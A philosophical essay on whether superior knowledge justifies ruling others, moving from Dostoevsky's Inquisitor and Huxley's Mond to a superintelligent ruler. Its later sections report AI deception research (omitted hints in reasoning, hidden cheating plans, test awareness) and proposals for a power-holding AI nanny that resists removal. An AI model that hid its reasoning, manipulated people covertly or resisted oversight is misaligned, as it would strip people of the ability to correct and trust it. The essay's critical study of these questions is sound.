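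The British philosopher David Pearce thinks Huxley has frightened people away from a good idea. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he argues that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all creatures, and he later wrote a long attack on *Brave New World*. He says Huxley gave his utopia shallow pleasures, a crude drug and a cruel caste system so that readers would recoil from engineered happiness in general. Pearce wants people's moods to range from happy to extremely happy, so that they would still respond to good and bad news. A composer could be less pleased with one symphony than another, and work harder on the next, without ever being miserable. Pearce also thinks low spirits make people submissive, so very happy people would be harder to rule.

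Pearce's criticism of Mond is strong. Mond assumes that deep feeling and serious thought require misery, and his only evidence is that *Othello* is sad. Many cheerful people have done excellent work, and depressed people often can't work at all. If Pearce is right, the World State's citizens don't need to be stupid to be happy, and their stupidity serves only to make them easy to manage.

Pearce has a harder time answering who would do the engineering. Parents who choose a more cheerful temperament for their child leave her able to disagree with them, but a government that sets everyone's mood would be tempted to make people happy about the government. Pearce could fairly reply that this is an argument against such governments, not against happiness. But some unhappiness is useful, such as a worker's anger at an employer who cheats him, and Pearce would need to show that people who are merely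 less delighted than usual would still bother to stop the employer.

### The right to be unhappy

At the end of his conversation with Mond, John says he doesn't want comfort. He wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", and adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have syphilis and cancer, to go hungry and to catch typhoid. After a long silence, John says, "I claim them all." Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to them.

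John accepts a false choice, however heroic he sounds. People can read Shakespeare without catching typhoid, and they can decide for themselves how to live and still accept a vaccine. Like the Inquisitor, who says that people can't have both freedom and bread, Mond wins the argument by deciding which goods come together, and he never explains why a society that can cure cancer must also ban *Othello*.

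In the foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley called it the book's most serious defect that John, the Savage, "is offered only two alternatives", an insane life in Utopia or an almost equally strange one in a primitive village. If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a community of exiles who cooperate freely, own things on a small scale and use science for human purposes. They would care about happiness, but would first ask whether something helped or hindered them in reaching the final purpose of human life. Farrell thinks the original deadlock does more justice to the problem than any practical solution could. The deadlock does make a better scene, but readers asking whether Mond is right need the third option, because without it Mond only has to show that his world is better than the village.

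Huxley may have made Mond's arguments persuasive because he agreed with some of them. Farrell describes essays from the same period in which Huxley distrusted democracy, supported selective breeding, and thought that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only way to save civilisation from collapse. He hoped for rulers who would use those means to improve people, and feared rulers like Mond, who want people stable and easily satisfied, but neither kind would have given the people they bred any say.

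The novel already contains something like the community Huxley wanted to add. The islands are full of people who have their own ideas and apparently live together without a civil war, although Mond doesn't say who does the menial work there. Mond tells Helmholtz, who is being sent to one, that he almost envies him.

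## Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule others for their good?

The Inquisitor and Mustapha Mond disagree about God, science and whether people need a purpose, but they justify their power in the same way. Each says he understands people better than they understand themselves, and concludes that he may rule them. Their evidence is poor, but even good evidence wouldn't justify that conclusion. A passenger may know the road better than the driver, and correctly say they should have turned left, without having any right to grab the wheel.

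The American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from knowing better. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he gives the example of someone who reasons, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Caplan had already argued in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us".

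Caplan has a point, because nobody would want patients in a waiting room to vote on a diagnosis. Knowledge must matter, but defenders of rule by the wise need to explain how it gives anyone a right to command others.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how this could happen. He thought an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose a walker is crossing a glacier with a guide. She has a reason to get home alive, whatever the guide says. If she is more likely to get home by following his orders than by using her own judgement, his orders bind her. When he says "go left", she follows the order instead of weighing it against her hunch that the right side looks safer, because she wanted a guide so that she wouldn't have to rely on her hunches.

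In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) sets out two further conditions. The guide must base his orders on her reasons, so he can't choose a longer route just because his cousin owns a hut on it. On the question at hand, deciding well must also matter more than deciding for oneself. Being an excellent judge of men wouldn't entitle the guide to choose her husband. Raz thought people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships.

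The Inquisitor could use Raz's account to fill the gap in his argument by saying that people have reason to want bread, peace and a quiet mind, and are more likely to get them by obeying the guardians than by deciding for themselves. This would connect his knowledge to his claim to rule much better than anything in his speech does.

But the Inquisitor wants to take over people's decisions about good and evil and what to live for, and it is hard to think of decisions that people have more reason to make themselves. He also fails a condition that Raz added in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Otherwise they would obey the right one only by luck. The Inquisitor's subjects obey because they believe that the guardians speak for Christ, and the guardians mean to stop them from finding out that this is false. This secrecy also makes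 the publicity condition hard to meet.

Raz didn't always require that citizens be able to recognise an authority as legitimate. Kirby points out that Raz elsewhere defends governments that act on true beliefs about the good life, even over citizens who will never share those beliefs. Raz imagines such a government telling people that they are bound by its laws "whether or not you agree with them". Kirby thinks Raz must choose. With the requirement, citizens keep their own judgement about whom to obey, but the government has no authority over people who sincerely disagree. The government keeps that authority if Raz drops the requirement, but then citizens' judgement no longer matters. Placani also criticises Raz over this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, thinks that Raz balances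 authority against people's moral independence without removing the conflict between them.

Dropping the condition would strengthen the Inquisitor's case, but not enough to justify his rule, because Raz says the justification must be "in principle publicly available" even where he lets a government rule people who disagree with it. For example, a Nazi living under a liberal government can read the constitution he rejects.

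Even a ruler who tells people the truth would have difficulty claiming authority through expertise. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many different views, people either have no reason to make a habit of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no single expert gains authority over everybody. *Political Authority and Expertise* adds that political questions are often so complex that nobody has reliable enough expertise. The walker can find a guide who has crossed the glacier two hundred times, but no ruler has had that much practice at governing countries.

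### Conly's case for coercion

Raz leaves open how often people would do better by obeying. In *Against Autonomy*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks they often would. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and force people to save more and borrow less.

Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he refused to believe her, and so would most people. He wants a drink, not a painful death, so stopping him serves his own purpose. Conly thinks ordinary life is full of similar cases. Psychologists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways, and she argues that telling them the facts often doesn't help. If it did, she says, there would be no new smokers. Most people already accept that even adults who have read a lot about their symptoms need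 a prescription for many medicines.

She also considers "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme automatically but letting them leave. She thinks nudges combine the faults of both approaches, because they manipulate people and still let them ruin themselves. She sees no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable paternalism, and thinks a government should ask only whether a particular law does more good than harm, including psychological harm.

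Some of Conly's argument is hard to answer. A woman who started smoking at fifteen and has tried to quit five times might well wish that somebody had stopped her. But Conly's main example has weakened since her book came out in 2013. She wrote that about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked despite warnings and high prices, and by 2022 the figure was below 12 per cent, without a ban.

Conly's evidence doesn't support the Inquisitor either. She says that poor reasoning is a general human weakness, so it can't justify giving one group power over the rest. Rulers like the Inquisitor would make the same mistakes as everybody else. She also insists on an elected government. Unlike the Inquisitor's subjects, a smoker under her laws would know that the government had banned cigarettes and could vote for a party that promised to bring them back.

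According to a review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Conly wants to use the state's power to help people achieve "their own goals and ends". But a person's own goals can conflict. A man of seventy may want to live to see his granddaughter grow up, but also enjoy his cigarette after dinner more than anything else in his day. If the state bans cigarettes, it decides for him which of these matters more, and medical knowledge can't answer that question.

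### Means, interests and what is worth living for

People who claim to know better may mean that they know how to get what someone wants, what would be good for that person, or what is worth living for. Suppose a potter has cancer in her right hand. Her surgeon makes a claim about means when she says that amputation will almost certainly save the potter's life and that nothing else will. She makes a claim about the potter's interests when she adds that the potter will be happy again within three years. If the surgeon also says that pottery isn't worth dying for, she is claiming to know what is worth living for.

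The potter has good reason to believe her surgeon about the means of treating her. She can't read a scan, but she can ask how many of the surgeon's patients survived and whether other surgeons agree. Even so, Estlund points out, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

Claims about a person's interests are harder to check, though other people are sometimes right about them. A friend may see that a woman's job is making her ill before the woman sees it herself. People also predict their own feelings badly. In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues reported that young academics expected to be much less happy for years if their university refused them a permanent post. Academics who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had got one. So the surgeon may well know better than the potter how the potter will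 feel in three years. But feeling happy is only one of the potter's interests, and she has information that the surgeon lacks, such as how she felt during the year she gave up pottery for an office job.

The surgeon has no track record to support her claim that pottery isn't worth dying for. Her former patients can tell her whether they are happy, but their answers don't show how much the potter should care about happiness. People who have thought hard about such questions disagree, and so do the Inquisitor and Mond.

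Estlund argues that if those who know best should rule, whoever has the true religion would be entitled to rule everyone who mistakenly doubts it. He thinks that even if the pope had "a pipeline to God's will", this wouldn't make it right to coerce atheists for Catholic reasons. In his view, a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones, but it needn't satisfy the crazy or the vicious. A potter in Seville could reasonably doubt that the guardians know what she should live for, since they themselves don't believe what they would tell her. Her objection would therefore count, even if the Inquisitor said that his people are children.

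Estlund thinks knowledge matters, though Caplan's reply might suggest otherwise. He says that tossing a coin would be fair to everybody, but nobody would want to make laws that way. He compares democracy to trial by jury, where a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because juries do better than chance. People can accept a jury's authority without agreeing that its members are wiser than they are.

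People do learn from others what is worth living for, as Alyosha learned from Zosima. But Alyosha had to find Zosima's teaching convincing and try to live by it himself, whereas a walker can follow a guide safely across a glacier without understanding the guide's reasons.

The Inquisitor's plan depends on knowing what is worth living for. He thinks contentment is worth more to most people than freedom of conscience, but his guardians could be experts at baking bread and predicting people's moods without knowing whether he is right.

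### Mill on choosing for oneself

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought a person should be free to choose even when others could choose better for him. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but never just for the adult's own good. He thought people could stop a man from stepping onto a bridge if he didn't know it was unsafe, since the man has no wish to fall into the river. Mill would therefore have agreed with Conly about the antifreeze, but not about the cigarettes, because most smokers know the risk.

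Mill thought that when the public interferes in someone's private life, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". That argument has no force against rulers who really do know better, but his argument about individuality still applies to them. He compared people's powers of judgement to muscles, which grow only with use. Anyone who lets others choose his plan of life, he said, needs no ability except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill admitted that such a man might keep to a good path, but asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. Kant also thought that guardians weaken the people they guide.

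The Inquisitor could answer that freedom suits strong people and is cruel to everyone else. Mill thought that only a few people are original, but that the rest benefit from seeing how those few live and copying what they like. The Inquisitor takes those examples away, because he burns original people or makes them guardians.

The Inquisitor could try to use an exception that Mill made. Mill's principle did not cover children or what he called "backward" societies, and he thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them. He worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. This should worry his admirers, because even a great defender of liberty found it easy to class millions of adults with children. But the exception wouldn't cover the guardians, who don't intend to improve anyone.

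The Inquisitor also expects people to come to him of their own accord and beg to be his slaves if he will feed them. Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we usually leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all his future choices, so respecting liberty can't be a reason to hold him to the sale.

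Mill says that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Some philosophers think this makes Mill a paternalist, since he refuses the man what he wants for the sake of the man's own freedom. But the man may still serve his master for as long as he likes, and he can leave if he changes his mind. People who submit to the guardians in return for bread during a famine can't take back their freedom after the harvest.

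### The potter and her surgeon

Suppose the potter refuses the operation. She says a life without making pots would be no use to her, and she would rather have one more good year. Suppose also that her surgeon is right, and that she would be happy again within three years of losing the hand.

The surgeon can explain the odds to the potter, give an opinion, and introduce her to a man who lost a hand and now teaches ceramics. The potter then knows more, and the decision is still hers. She may even ask the surgeon to decide for her, as people often sensibly do.

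The surgeon can also tell the potter bluntly that she is making a terrible mistake, ask her to wait two weeks, and suggest that she talk to her sister. A good friend would do the same, and a patient in shock may need someone to slow her down. But the surgeon goes too far if she threatens to leave the potter's pain untreated unless the potter agrees, because a threat gives the potter no better reason to think that pottery isn't worth dying for.

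If the surgeon sedates the potter and amputates her hand against her will, she ends up happy, as predicted. Conly's antifreeze example can't justify this, because the potter knows exactly what she is refusing. Extending Mill's view of slavery to her case, on the grounds that the dead can't make choices any more than slaves can, would also let anyone forcibly stop a mountaineer from climbing or a soldier from volunteering.

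In a very similar real case, a gas explosion in Texas in 1973 blinded Donald "Dax" Cowart, a former air force pilot, and burned about two-thirds of his body. He repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die. They gave him agonising treatment for more than a year, with his mother's consent but against his will. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy, but until he died in 2019 he also said that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. Other patients have been grateful for being overruled, and a doctor who overrides a frantic refusal in the first few days, until the patient can think clearly, has a much better defence. But Cowart agreed with his doctors about how his life had turned out, and still denied that this had given them the right to decide.

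Finally, the surgeon can deceive the potter. She can promise the potter that an artificial hand will let her make pots as well as before, although the surgeon knows this is false. The potter signs the form cheerfully, and nobody has to hold her down. This is gentler than force in some ways, but a patient whose doctor has forced her knows it and can complain, sue or warn others. The deceived potter has no reason to do so, because she thinks she made the decision herself. If a doctor's right to operate comes from consent, the potter's signature doesn't give her doctor that right, because the surgeon got it by lying.

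The potter will eventually try the artificial hand and learn the truth. She may then doubt everything doctors tell her, including things that could save her life. The guardians, by contrast, promise heaven after death, so nobody can come back and report whether the promise was kept.

### The kind master

Even a surgeon who lies has power over the potter in only one matter, and she can go to a different hospital. The guardians would control her marriage, children, bread and conscience for life. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls such power domination, because its holders can interfere whenever they like and answer to nobody. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, meaning master. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free basically meant being free of a "boss".

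The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a kind master who has the right to whip his slaves for fun but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with a person, these slaves would be fairly free, which many people find absurd. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that in Roman thinking a slave lacked freedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

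A master can harm a slave without ever using the whip. Because she knows he could use it, she will laugh at his jokes, hide her opinions and study his face when he comes home. Her good treatment depends on him, and later his heir, being kind. The Inquisitor's people would have to watch their rulers' moods in the same way.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny challenged Pettit's view in 2023. He thinks the deeper complaint is about being someone's inferior, and doubts that freedom from domination is a good guide to what the state should do. The Inquisitor's subjects could make either complaint, since their rulers call them weak and vile and decide everything for them.

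Any government can interfere with people, so Pettit needs a way to tell an ordinary tax office from a master. He argues that the people must control the government's power through elections, courts and the chance to protest against its decisions. Conly's ban on cigarettes could meet this condition, however much smokers disliked it. The guardians would not meet it even if they never hurt anyone, because the people would have no control over them.

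The Inquisitor acts like a kind master once, when he opens the cell door and lets Christ go. Nothing obliged him to do it, and no court could have overruled him if Christ's kiss had not moved him.

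## Would the argument succeed if the ruler were a superintelligence?

The Inquisitor's subjects would depend on the tempers of a hundred thousand guardians, much as a kind master's slaves depend on his. Some people hope that a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought, could do better. It would not get old or tired, and it might keep promises that the guardians could not. Nobody has built one yet, but people have proposed for more than twenty years that one should protect or guide mankind.

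### Bread without a bargain

The Inquisitor says that free people will always go hungry. A superintelligence might breed better crops and run the farms and bakeries with robots. Free people would then have plenty to eat, and he would have nothing to offer in exchange for their freedom. A superintelligence could still refuse to feed anyone who disobeyed it, but it couldn't claim that scarcity had forced it to. It might also prevent religious wars by finding and disabling weapons, which sounds easier than getting billions of people to worship the same thing.

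The Inquisitor's guardians hand out bread that other people bake, so they depend on bakers, who can go on strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and military service. If AI systems took over that work, people could lose much of their influence without anybody planning it. The subjects of a superintelligence might eat far better than the Inquisitor's but have no form of protest that would hurt their ruler.

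The Inquisitor also says that people need something to live for, even when they have plenty of bread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. A father who enjoys teaching his daughter to read would know that a machine could teach her better. Bostrom thinks that people could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial challenges, as game players do now. Some purposes might also survive because they need a particular person. If a man promised a dying friend that he would visit her grave, sending a robot wouldn't keep the promise. People in Bostrom's world find these purposes without a ruler to supply them, although those who most enjoy being needed might be disappointed.

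### Knowing people one by one

A superintelligence could replace the Inquisitor's hundred thousand sorrowful rulers. A single system could hear every confession and answer every doubt, and it might not suffer at all. The Inquisitor's plan would then have a better balance of happiness over suffering, because nobody would have to be unhappy for everyone else's sake. Replacing human rulers would also remove corrupt officers, such as one who arrests a heretic to take his house.

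A superintelligence could also test the Inquisitor's claim that most people are too weak for freedom of conscience. He judges by people whom his courts have frightened, whereas a superintelligence could follow millions who grew up making their own decisions. It might find that he is wrong. If it found that he was partly right, and that some people really are miserable whenever they have to decide for themselves, it would know who they were and could offer them help while leaving everyone else alone. The Inquisitor treats nearly everyone as a child because he thinks of people as a mass, and a ruler who knew each person would not have that excuse.

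Intelligence alone probably wouldn't show whether there is life after death, and predicting what people will do wouldn't settle what they should live for. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to forgive her father, and a superintelligence correctly predicts that she will be happier in ten years if she never sees him again. She may still think she ought to visit him. If the machine reasoned about ethics better than any philosopher, she would be foolish not to listen to it. But Estlund's objection to rule by experts would still apply, because being right about her duty wouldn't give the machine authority over her.

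### Obedience without a lie

The Inquisitor thinks that rulers have to lie to win people's consciences. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, suggests that a superintelligence might win them without trying, because people would come to think of it as infallible. He points out that nobody checks the answer when a one-dollar calculator multiplies two five-digit numbers. If people extended this trust to a system that seemed to know everything, they might hand it all their decisions, which he calls a "technocratic theocracy". It would have its own miracle, mystery and authority, since it would cure diseases, nobody could follow its reasoning, and everyone would consult it.

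Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others. It then names a hundred people to be killed the next day for the good of future generations, about as many as the Inquisitor burned in a day. Uyar leaves open how the public would react and offers no data. His comparison with a calculator is also a poor model for this kind of trust. People trust calculators because anyone can check a sum by hand, and they would soon throw away a calculator that got sums wrong. Nobody could check in the same way whether the hundred deaths had helped future generations.

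People rely on today's much weaker AI systems. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments. Some could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to get some puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong.

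Questions of conscience are closer to the Inquisitor's subject than puzzles, which few people mind having solved for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for ones that could distort what users believed, valued or did. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was higher when people asked about relationships. Claude sometimes passed firm moral judgement on a user's partner, or wrote a personal message that the user apparently sent word for word. Users rated such conversations more highly than others, much as the Inquisitor would expect. The researchers also found that the rate was rising, but fewer than one conversation in a thousand is weak evidence that most people long to hand over their consciences.

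### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed something like the guardians. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argues that technology is making it easier for a few people to do enormous damage, and that governments are too slow to stop them. He would therefore build a machine somewhat more intelligent than people and connect it to worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. The machine would prevent disasters and help to end disease and scarcity while people worked out how to create a greater intelligence safely. Goertzel says he hates bosses, but he thinks the nanny may be necessary, as government is.

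This argument is better than the Inquisitor's because it doesn't depend on people being too weak to run their own lives. Someone who can decide for herself what to live for still can't protect herself from a stranger who releases a plague. Goertzel also expects mankind to grow up, so the nanny would have to give up power within 200 years. He would make the nanny very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance", and willing to listen to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood its goals.

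These safeguards are weaker than they look. Goertzel's rule about the majority resembles Kant's publicity condition, but the nanny would predict what the majority opposed, and nobody would have to see the prediction. Employers can dismiss an ordinary nanny, but Goertzel's would have orders to prevent any technology that threatened its work, which would probably include anything people could use to remove it. When its time was up, it would hand the world to a more intelligent AI, so people would never regain control. A journal version published in 2012, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, mentions a nanny that would hold back greater machine intelligence for ever.

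When critics object that power corrupts, Goertzel answers that this is a fact about human psychology, and that he sees no reason why a machine with fixed goals should become selfish. He may well be right, but selfishness isn't the only danger. The Inquisitor, as Ivan describes him, wants nothing for himself and does terrible things in sincere pursuit of a bad goal. A machine whose makers had slightly misdescribed human welfare could do the same, and Goertzel wants his AI nanny to be strongly inhibited from changing its goals. He admits that this problem has no perfect solution, but says the nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. According to a wiki entry, *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe one would mean first solving most of the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve.

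### What Fred would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, tried to design a superintelligence that would take its goals from the people it served. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. He proposed that a superintelligence should act on the volition of all mankind, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree.

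The Inquisitor could try to use this idea by claiming that the crowd in Seville would choose his rule if they understood themselves as well as he does. Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of abuse and says nobody should act on a friend's supposed wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine that could examine Fred's brain. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing. If Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him.

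But he didn't want the machine to manage people's lives. In his sketch of a pleasant future, it would set a few background rules, like laws of nature, which anyone could learn in a reasonable time. The machine would need much less agreement among people's volitions to prevent something than to steer everyone towards something. He also warned against machines that protect people from harm without regard for their liberty. Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete when he published it. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki entry, he recommends the plan only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can give an AI such complicated goals.

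Yudkowsky's most useful idea is a test of fairness. He imagines members of al-Qaeda writing a superintelligence and asks what advice he would want them to follow. He wouldn't want them to build in their own morality for ever, so he concludes he shouldn't build in his. The Inquisitor fails this test. He takes charge of everyone's conscience and lies about it, but he would hardly advise the socialists to do the same, since he thinks they will lead people to ruin.

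But mankind's volition would still be a prediction about imaginary people, who might reach different conclusions if they heard different arguments, or the same ones in a different order. The machine might announce that everyone would want guardians if they knew enough. Yudkowsky admits that people might be unable to understand some of these predictions, and they could then accept them only on trust, as the Inquisitor's people accept mystery. Even after long reflection, many people might also want to go on running their own affairs less well than a machine would. Yudkowsky says that the system should then replace itself or shut down.

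### Three ways to help

Fred's boxes also help compare three ways a superintelligence might look after people. It could guide them secretly, advise them openly, or guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection and otherwise leave them free.

| Arrangement | What it does for Fred | What Fred thinks | How a mistake would come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden guidance | Moves the diamond into box A | He guessed right | It probably wouldn't |
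| Open advice | Tells him to try box B, and lets him choose | His adviser recommends box B | He can look in both boxes |
| Guaranteed floor | Removes any bomb from the boxes and leaves the diamond where it is | Nobody may put bombs in boxes | People can object to the rule |

Hidden guidance is the best version of the Inquisitor's plan, because nobody goes hungry or is burned. But if the machine secretly moves a diamond to wherever Fred guesses it is, he wrongly concludes that he is good at guessing and may bet his house on the next guess. The machine would have to keep making his guesses right for the rest of his life. It might also be wrong about what people want. Suppose it delays a woman's train so that she will meet a man who would make her happier than the one she was travelling to see. If it has misjudged her, she will blame the railway, just as Plato's citizens blame the rigged lottery.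 She never agreed to the machine's guidance, and she can't object to it because she doesn't know about it.

If the machine advises Fred openly, he knows that it is advising him and can ignore it. This might also ease the pain of choosing, as a clear recommendation seemed to do in the experiments about the baby on a ventilator.

Some developers say they want their systems to work this way. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it not to tell even white lies, not to manipulate people, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would approve of that reliance on reflection. These are much higher standards than the Inquisitor's. But the document describes what a company hopes for, and users have no vote on whether the company keeps it.

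A floor of protection might guarantee people food, medical care and safety from violence, and leave them to decide what to live for. London and Heidari (2023) give an account of helpful AI in *Beneficent Intelligence* that fits this arrangement. They hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each important part of life, and that people also need to be able to form, pursue and revise their own plans. They reject the idea that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale of value, whereas the Inquisitor counts only contentment. On their account, a system that helps an old man do the shopping he wants is assisting him, while one that overrides him for his own good may be unjustifiably paternalistic.

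The floor deals with the Inquisitor's complaints about peace and material need. It does less about his complaint that freedom makes people unhappy, so it would work best with open advice. People would also disagree about how high to set it. Conly would presumably want it to include a ban on cigarettes, and Mill wouldn't. A superintelligence could tell them how many lives a ban would save, but they would still have to decide whether that justified overruling the smokers.

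### An adviser nobody can out-argue

Open advice becomes less open as the adviser gets more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after being paid to research the topics, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

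The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different human groups. In a separate study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

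The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the length and speed of its replies. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is fairly encouraging, because it suggests people could limit an adviser's influence by making it answer slowly and briefly. But a superintelligence might also be better at choosing its words, and then limits on length and speed wouldn't help much.

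Being persuaded by facts is also different from giving up one's conscience, since a voter who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is using her judgement. But she has to be able to trust the facts, and several of the same researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments also tested only single, short conversations about public policy, so they don't show how years of advice from the same system would affect someone's idea of right and wrong.

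An adviser this persuasive also weakens the defence that people agreed to its rule. The Inquisitor gets people's agreement by hiding the truth from them. A superintelligence might get it by telling them only true reasons to agree and leaving out the reasons not to. People could protect themselves by hearing from several independent advisers, or by going without advisers for a long time before deciding the most important questions. They would have to insist on these protections before they came to depend on one adviser.

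### Who would be the master?

A ruler strong enough to guarantee the floor would also be strong enough to take it away. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that algorithms already have this kind of unaccountable power over people. In his example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that advertisements for rings won't follow him around and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him doing anything, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't question.

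Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that rule by algorithm could make people freer. They say an algorithm has no will of its own and no bad moods that make it treat people worse. A ruler without moods would be an improvement for the Inquisitor's subjects. But a superintelligence that pursued goals and chose how to reach them would resemble a master much more than a loan-approval program does. Sparks and Jayaram also say that if a bank uses an algorithm, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and the algorithm mustn't simply carry out its creators' will.

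It could be hard to stop a superintelligence's creators from ruling through it, or to stop someone else from taking it from them. *SIAI CV critique*, a reply to Yudkowsky's proposal, predicted that the American government would take over any small group that was about to build such a system. It recalled that the authorities had moved against a researcher named Davida, whose work on encryption threatened their ability to read foreign codes. A president or company director who controlled a superintelligence would be a human guardian like the Inquisitor, but with much better tools and no need for the rest of his hundred thousand rulers.

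Someone can interfere with another person without becoming their master. Pettit, whom Hamilton quotes, says that an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drink. The friend is acting on the alcoholic's own wishes and can't do much to him if he changes his mind. People could ask a superintelligence for the same kind of help, including advice on every question of conscience if they wanted it. The arrangement would be safe only if they could end it, and no one has explained how people would take back control from something far cleverer than they are.

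### Could anyone check that it was kind?

The Inquisitor's subjects couldn't tell a loving cardinal from a cynical one, and people would have the same trouble with a superintelligence. A long record of good deeds would be some evidence, but a system that wanted power would also have reason to behave well until it had enough.

Developers already look for dishonesty in their systems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it, as if the Inquisitor had to think aloud in front of witnesses. But the written reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI reported the same year that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, the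 model learned to leave out the plans and went on cheating.

Training can reduce deception, at least in tests. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that they had trained the o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across their tests. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. o3 is old by now, but a superintelligence would presumably be even better at spotting a test.

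A computer can confirm that a theorem is true even when people don't understand why, but nobody has a similar checker for a ruler's kindness, because nobody can write down exactly what a kind ruler would do in every case. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) discusses a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. Some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in eighty-eight hours. It is 166 pages long, and as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read all of it. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Gamburd, a mathematician, regrets that people may come to know that theorems are true without understanding why.

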